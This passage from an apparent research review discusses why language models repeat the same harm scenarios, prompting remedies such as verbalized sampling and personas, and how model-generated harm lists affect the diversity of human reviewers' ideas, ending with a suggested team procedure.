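The studies show that models repeat themselves a lot, but not that they do so more than people, because neither study measured how varied human answers are. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. For harms, the best human comparison is still AHA!, where GPT-3 and the crowd produced about the same number of types of harm, though GPT-3 dates from 2020.

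### Where the repetition comes from

The first cause is the training text, because harms that people often write about become likely answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simpler question by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states and give a probability for each. Its probabilities were close to how often the states appear in a large public collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match). When asked directly for a state, the model mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. Training text therefore explains some of the imbalance, but something else exaggerates it. In the closest test with harms, Allaham and Diakopoulos fine-tuned a model on news, and its mix of harms moved towards that of the news.

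The exaggeration probably comes from post-training, when developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour typical text even when it is no better. They write the rating of an answer $y$ as

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

where $u(y)$ is its real quality, $p_0(y)$ is its probability before this stage and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Training raises the rating, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its earlier state. Among equally good answers, the best solution is

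$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ larger than 1, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and a harm that was nine times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. Halving the temperature would have the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of the bias in ratings of ordinary chatbot answers, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with harm scenarios.

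Other work points to the same stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which training on preferences reduced variety, while training on sample answers did not. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, every answer to the question had the same meaning. That isn't always a fault, since some of those questions have one right answer. The paper also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can also be too varied, depending on the model and the data.

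Prompts can narrow the answers further. The stakeholder lists GPT-3 wrote for AHA! closely resembled the example in its prompt. The example probably caused this, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't run the same prompt without it. They did show that naming a type of harm in the question changed the answers.

Asking for plausible harms may also exclude unusual ones. La Malfa and colleagues capped the number of scenarios per task partly to avoid very speculative cases, and nobody has measured what the cap removed. People who filter the results may make the problem worse by discarding real harms that are unfamiliar, since Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people judge things they can easily recall to be more likely. A team could test the effect of the prompt's wording by asking one model for plausible harms and then for possible harms "however unusual", and having engineers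 check both lists before anyone filters them.

### Whose harms, and whose institutions

A varied list of harms can still cover only the problems of office workers in rich countries. AHA!'s stakeholder lists leave out disabled and older people. La Malfa and colleagues took their tasks from a US database and acknowledge that it may miss informal work and working conditions outside the US. Scenarios based on it could leave out a street trader who loses customers because a rival uses an AI agent to run deliveries.

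The models may also assume that the police, courts and regulators work as they do in a rich democracy. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 400 messages from fictional people who have few options. The messages are based on reports by the United Nations and Human Rights Watch, and they hint at the obstacle each person faces without stating it. In one, a doctoral student in the United States has to choose between attending her father's burial and finishing her degree, because a travel ban would keep her from coming back.

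Fifteen models replied, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also scored all the replies from 1 to 5. All fifteen scored lower on whether the person could follow the advice than on whether the model had understood the situation, by 24% on average. GPT-6.1 Sol, which did best, scored 4.17 and 4.41. The models often recommended institutions that the person couldn't safely use. For example, they advised a North Korean teenager who had found a suspicious device to contact the local authorities.

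This is only indirect evidence that models miss harms. Iranmanesh and colleagues asked for advice, not lists of harms, and most of the models understood the situations fairly well. A model is more likely to name the right harm but underestimate its consequences. For example, it may assume that a rejected nurse can appeal to a regulator and describe a delay of a few weeks, when a nurse whose visa depends on having a job might have to leave the country. Nobody has yet tested whether models make this mistake in harm scenarios.

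The researchers' attempts to generate the messages are more relevant. They tried several methods with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, but the generated messages stated the obstacle outright, hid it too well or described it as an outsider would. A harm scenario can state the obstacle outright, but describing it as an outsider would is still a problem.

One of the messages came from a Somali woman with lasting pain from genital cutting. In the human-written version, she says the pain was normal for all the girls at home. In the model's version, she recalls what happened to her as a child and asks whether it is connected to her symptoms. Iranmanesh and colleagues argue that someone who grew up where the practice is normal would be unlikely to make that connection.

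The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so it is unclear how common they are. Its method of checking the hand-written messages would also suit harm scenarios. Fifty-seven people from 37 countries read messages set in their own region and guessed who was writing. They recognised the situation in 189 of 200 messages. A hospital that recruits abroad could ask nurses from those countries to review the scenarios about them.

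Stereotypes of victims and offenders have received less attention. None of the harm-generation studies discussed so far appears to report which groups the models portray as victims or offenders. A team could generate 200 misuse scenarios and count the nationalities, ages and sexes of the offenders and victims, then change one detail in the system description, such as a hospital's location, and generate the scenarios again. If moving the hospital from Oslo to Lagos doubled the share of scenarios about forged certificates, the team should check local records before treating the difference as real.

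### Personas and other rewordings

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a recruiter or a sceptic. It changes the text that the model continues, which makes different answers likely. Fröhling and colleagues used personas with different attitudes to AI. In a pilot without personas, over 90% of the final consequences were risks and the rest were mostly benefits. In one later run with personas, people classified only 25 of the 75 consequences as risks. Optimistic personas therefore make an assessment more balanced, but they are of little use to a team that only wants harms.

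The personas also often repeated one another's risks, though duplicates were rare within a single persona's list. Many of these overlaps must have been only approximate, because the software removed just two of the 27 risks in one run.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested reworded prompts that asked for metaphors on 12 topics, collecting 50 answers to each prompt from each of 15 models. One rewording had the model act as a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most models would write and then do something else. The table compares the plain prompt with the rewordings that had the largest effects.

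| Measure | Plain prompt | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the embeddings | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Share of the most common idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97–3.99 |
| Answers that fitted no clear idea | 20% | 39–45% |

(The share of the most common idea leaves out the answers in the last row.)

Effective rank estimates how many independent ways the answers differ. It almost tripled, yet the number of ideas rose by less than one, and that increase was not statistically significant. Much of the extra variety may therefore have been new wording. This is hard to settle because an answer that fits no clear idea (last row) could be nonsense or could contain an idea too unusual to label. The researchers didn't measure whether quality fell.

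The *HearsayBench* failures suggest that personas based on nationality or occupation may also produce an outsider's idea of a person's life. A model asked to answer as a nurse from Ghana may usefully bring up visas and foreign degrees, but its answer can't replace a conversation with one.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues recommend a different change to the prompt, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each. For the hospital, the prompt might be "Give five ways this ranking could harm a nurse, with the probability of each answer, and choose only answers with a probability below 0.10."

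They argue that the method works because each kind of request has a different typical answer. When a prompt asks for one harm, the typical answer is the most familiar harm. When it asks for a list, the typical answer is a set of related harms with roughly equal weight. When it also asks for probabilities, the typical answer is a spread of harms closer to the distribution the model learned before post-training.

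For poems, stories and jokes, this method made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. It recovered about two thirds of the diversity the model had before post-training. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, with no measured loss of factual accuracy or safety. Larger models gained more. These results are strong, but the models date from 2025 or earlier. The tasks also didn't include harm scenarios, and higher ratings for jokes don't show that unusual harms would remain plausible.

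The main diversity figures also measure differences in meaning, not the number of separate ideas. The metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected offer some evidence on the number of ideas. They asked for only one metaphor per answer, but 132 of the 750 answers gave several. The answers compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in answers with several metaphors. Asking for several harms may bring out rare ones in the same way. However, five models gave most of the answers with several metaphors, so differences between models could explain part of the result.

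In verbalized sampling, a probability of 0.03 is the model's estimate of how likely it is to give that answer, and it isn't a reliable measure of how likely the harm is. The nurse's unreadable degree could be a rare answer and still affect hundreds of applicants, so a team that sorted harms by these probabilities could put serious ones at the bottom.

### Ruling out earlier answers

A team can also ask for more harms while listing the ones it already has. Nahar and colleagues did something similar by showing GPT-4o its first stories as examples of what to avoid. If the excluded answers had a combined probability of $P$ and the model obeys perfectly, the probability of any remaining harm $i$ rises to

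$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - P}$$

Suppose eight familiar harms make up 90% of a model's answers, and another harm makes up 0.5%. On average, it would take 200 answers for that harm to appear. If the team excludes the eight familiar harms, the other harm's probability rises to 5% and the average falls to 20 answers.

The model may rephrase an excluded harm, so that "she gets no interview" returns as "she misses the chance to meet the employer". The team should therefore exclude the whole type of harm, not only the sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker form of exclusion, in which they kept asking for "another" joke or story in the same conversation. They found that verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, gave more variety. They also combined the two methods by asking for five answers with probabilities and then five more.

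The remaining answers will get worse at some point because nonsense becomes more likely along with the rare harms. Zhang and colleagues saw quality fall when they asked for too many answers at once. A team can request answers in batches and stop when reviewers reject most of a batch.

### Other models and settings

Using several model families gives less variety than the number of models suggests. Jiang and colleagues warn that models with similar training may share the same gaps, as the three models that left out environmental harms did. But the similarity scores they report may overstate the problem, because the lowest average between two models was 0.71, about the same score that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. A second model is easy to try, and it is worth keeping if it adds valid harms that more answers from the first model don't.

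Models without instruction tuning have not gone through the post-training that favours typical answers. Zhang and colleagues found these models' output more varied, as their theory predicts. But such a model only continues text, so a team has to write the start of a harm list for it, and the model may then follow the pattern of the team's examples. Allaham and Diakopoulos's fine-tuned Mistral-7B produced a broader mix of harms than the instruction-tuned version, but they had also trained it on news, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

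Changing how software picks the next token has done less to vary output. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which allows a high temperature but removes any token much less likely than the top one. At a temperature of 2, 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. They conclude that developers also need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one failed setting is weak evidence for this, especially as their reanalysis of min-p's original human tests found no gain in diversity. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other options for developers, including DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers in the training data. A hospital that buys access to a finished model can change only the prompt and perhaps a few settings.

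### Counting harms instead of wording

None of these studies shows whether a remedy adds valid harms. To find out, a team could generate 100 scenarios with a plain prompt and 100 with each remedy, using the same model. Reviewers who don't know which prompt produced each scenario would first decide whether the system could cause the harm, then group the valid scenarios by who is harmed, how and with what result.

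Suppose the plain prompt gives 95 valid scenarios that describe 20 different harms. A persona prompt gives 90 valid scenarios and 21 harms, but 19 of those harms are already on the plain list, so the persona has changed the wording and added only two harms. Verbalized sampling gives 75 valid scenarios and 32 harms, 15 of them new. Its scenarios are the least plausible on average, but it is the most useful method if the team has time to reject the 25 invalid ones.

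The team should also run the plain prompt a second time, because another 100 ordinary answers would add some harms by chance. If the second run adds six harms, verbalized sampling's real advantage is about nine harms.

The effective number of ideas, which Schaeffer and colleagues used, is less suitable for this purpose. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that express idea $i$, it is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

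If 90 of 100 scenarios describe one harm and the other ten each describe a different one, the effective number is only 1.7. This fairly reflects how repetitive the list is, but the team still has eleven harms to consider.

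## How generated harms affect people's own ideas

Reading a model's list of harms can help or hinder people in thinking of others. Suppose a recruiter reads that a rejected nurse may end up working nights as a care assistant. This might remind her of the agency nurses who cover nights at her hospital, whom she hadn't considered. It might also keep her thinking about nurses' working hours, so that she never considers the patients on the short-staffed ward. Psychologists call the second effect fixation.

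### Longer lists, fewer different harms

Fixation can be hard to notice because each person's list may get longer even as the team finds fewer different harms. Suppose five reviewers each list six harms without help. Two are on everyone's list and the other four are unique to each reviewer, so the team has 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 different harms. If all five first read the same model-generated list, each might copy the same seven harms from it and add two that nobody else has. Each reviewer now has nine harms, but the team has only 7 + 5 × 2 = 17 different ones.

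If $m$ people share $s$ harms and each adds $u$ that nobody else has, the team's total is

$$D = s + mu$$

In this example, the model's list raises $s$ by five and lowers $u$ by two. A reviewer working alone therefore finds three more harms and a pair finds one more, but a team of three or more finds fewer. If the five reviewers had written their own lists first, they would have kept all 22 harms and added any new ones from the model.

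### Experiments with stories and toys

Most of the evidence comes from tasks unrelated to harm. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, one could ask GPT-4 for a single story idea, and one could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

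Access to five AI ideas raised the stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which here meant how publishable the story seemed. The writers who had scored lowest on a short creativity test gained the most. But the stories in both AI groups were also more alike. Their similarity to the rest of their group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and slightly less, 0.72 points, with five. These increases are modest, since the unaided stories' scores spanned 8.1 points.

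Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short, cryptic suggestions for artists. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT. Both tools offered help, so help alone doesn't explain the difference. The cards may have preserved variety because people had to supply the ideas themselves. The experiment had only 36 participants, though, and needed replication.

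In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed earlier experiments and found a more dramatic result. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today reports that the ideas from people without AI were all unique. Harm lists are unlikely to show such a sharp contrast, because reviewers who work alone already name many of the same obvious harms.

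Two meta-analyses, which pool results from several experiments, also found that AI use makes people's ideas more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) puts the loss of diversity at 0.86 standard deviations, or 0.66 without one outlying result, based on only six comparisons from four studies. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a small effect of about a third of a standard deviation, based on 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. This is probably the better estimate because it draws on more studies. The same paper found a stronger effect in tasks that restrict what counts as a relevant idea, and listing the harms of one particular system is such a task.

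The narrowing can be avoided. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 story plots from ten AI personas. People given these plots wrote stories as diverse as those of people working alone. The paper suggests that the narrowing may come from giving everyone the same assistant. It checks the plots' variety with embeddings, which can mistake new wording for new ideas. Even so, giving people different lists of harms is an easy precaution.

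The direction of these results probably carries over to harms, but the size may not. In the story and toy experiments, each person submitted one piece of work, so using the model's idea generally meant giving up their own, whereas a reviewer can write down both. Overlap also matters less between reviewers than between stories. If all five reviewers name the nurse's unreadable degree, the team loses something only if they left out other harms to do so.

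### Teams that listed harms

The experiment in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* comes much closer to the hospital's task. Its 54 participants worked in ten teams, six on a companion chatbot and four on a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half of the teams could use GPT-4.1. Together, the teams produced these totals:

| | With GPT-4.1 | Without |
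|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Chatbot: remedies | 78 | 54 |
| Kidney system: risks | 46 | 42 |
| Kidney system: benefits | 33 | 27 |
| Kidney system: remedies | 59 | 29 |

The paper reports that teams using AI wrote 48% more entries for the chatbot and 22% more for the kidney system. The 22% matches only the benefits, and the kidney system's totals of 138 and 98 entries give 41%. The increase in risks was much smaller, at 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. Each condition had three teams for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, so one team that wrote many entries could account for either difference. Raters found the assisted teams' chatbot risks somewhat more plausible and severe, but no more novel.

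Fewer than a quarter of the assisted teams' 380 entries came directly from the model, so people in those teams wrote more than 285 themselves, compared with 261 in the teams without AI. This suggests that the model prompted some of people's own ideas and didn't just replace them, though the gap is small for a comparison with five teams in each group.

The assisted chatbot teams also ended up less anxious and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend (2.74 against 1.97 out of 5). Most of their extra entries were benefits and remedies, which may explain the change. The risk for a hospital is that a team could be reassured by a longer document without having found many more harms.

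Zhou and colleagues gave 40 young chatbot users, in 11 teams, a list of risks to read before filling in a Futures Wheel. Six teams read risks generated by a network of AI agents, and five read risks listed by AI practitioners. The teams with the AI-generated list wrote an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the entire difference came from later ones.

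This is encouraging, since later consequences are harder to imagine. But every team worked with a list, so the difference may have arisen because the practitioners' list limited people's ideas, not because the model's list helped. The teams that read the practitioners' list named no failures of the AI system itself, while the others averaged 3.5. Either list could have led people to think of the kinds of risk it contained. Neither this experiment nor the one with GPT-4.1 measured whether different teams' lists became more alike, so the narrowing that researchers found with stories remains untested for harms.

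### Who should go first

Few experiments can show whether people should write their own ideas before or after seeing the model's. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies, and in 46 of them the model generated all the ideas.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters when people start using a language model. They asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after writing at least three ideas of their own.

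| Average | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.87 | 5.57 |
| Overlap with GPT-4's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in own creativity (out of 7) | 4.63 | 5.30 |
| Sense of ownership (out of 7) | 3.97 | 4.99 |

The difference in the number of ideas narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.063$), and the variety within each person's list didn't differ significantly. The difference in overlap was significant ($d = 0.75$), but the measure has a flaw. If $s_k$ is the similarity between a person's idea and the model's suggestion $k$, the score for that idea is

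$$\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

This score grows with the number of suggestions. Someone who asked for eight suggestions instead of four would score about 41% higher even if each suggestion were just as similar to their idea. The actual gap between the groups was 39%, so if people who started with GPT-4 also asked it for more suggestions, that alone could explain much of the result.

Qin and colleagues' experiment is only limited evidence for writing first. The people who wrote first also spent about two minutes longer on the task. Everyone was also told not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, but a team listing harms has to consider that. The stronger argument for writing first is that people can't copy a list they haven't seen. Buçinca and colleagues likewise recommended AHA! mainly as a second check, and teams with GPT-4.1 tended to use it when they were stuck or short of time. One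 participant said nobody on their team wanted the tool's help before thinking of some ideas themselves.

A better experiment would give every team the same total time. Some teams would see a model's list of harms at the start, some would see the same list halfway through, and some would never see it. Researchers would then count the different valid harms that each team listed and that all the teams in each group listed together.

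### Accepting the list and losing practice

Time pressure can tempt people to accept whatever the model suggests. A participant in the GPT-4.1 experiment said that people using the tool under pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". This is one person's impression, but Herdel and colleagues also suspected that some compliance experts simply accepted ExploreGen's legal labels.

Over time, people may also lose the habit of looking for harms themselves. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper rather than an experiment, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the mental skills people need to oversee it. PsyPost's report on the larger meta-analysis also mentions the researchers' preliminary evidence that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI.

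By contrast, people listed more harms without help immediately after using Farsight. The two findings are compatible, because a tool can teach people a useful way to look for harms and still leave them all considering the same kinds of harm. Nobody seems to have tested how months of use affect the harms a team lists unaided.

### A procedure for a design team

For the hospital ranking, a team could work as follows. The timings are judgement throughout.

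1. Everyone spends 15 minutes writing harms alone, before anybody opens the model. Qin and colleagues' experiment gives this limited support. Working alone also means that people don't have to wait for others to finish speaking, a known problem in group brainstorming.
2. One person merges the lists, removes the names and saves a copy. This is judgement, but it lets the team see later what the model added.
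3. Anyone who is stuck asks the model for a hint, such as "Who covers the empty shifts?" Participants in the GPT-4.1 workshops preferred hints to finished ideas early on, but nobody has tested whether hints lead to more harms.
4. The team opens the model's full list, and each member starts with a different part, such as harms to applicants or harms to patients. The persona experiment gives indirect support for this, from stories.
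5. Anyone may add a harm. To add one of the model's, a member has to explain in their own words how the ranking would cause it. This is judgement, meant to prevent copying.
6. Nobody strikes out a harm alone. Two people have to agree and write down their reason, and the harm stays in an appendix. This is also judgement. It protects harms that seem implausible only because they are unfamiliar.
7. Someone who hasn't read the model's list looks for stakeholders and uses with few harms or none. The team then asks nurses what is missing, and shows them the list only after they have answered. No experiment has tested this step, but it follows the same reasoning as writing first.
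8. The team does the review early in a meeting, when there is still time to disagree, and assesses an occasional system without the model. If its unaided lists get shorter or more alike over the years, it should use the model less. This is judgement too.
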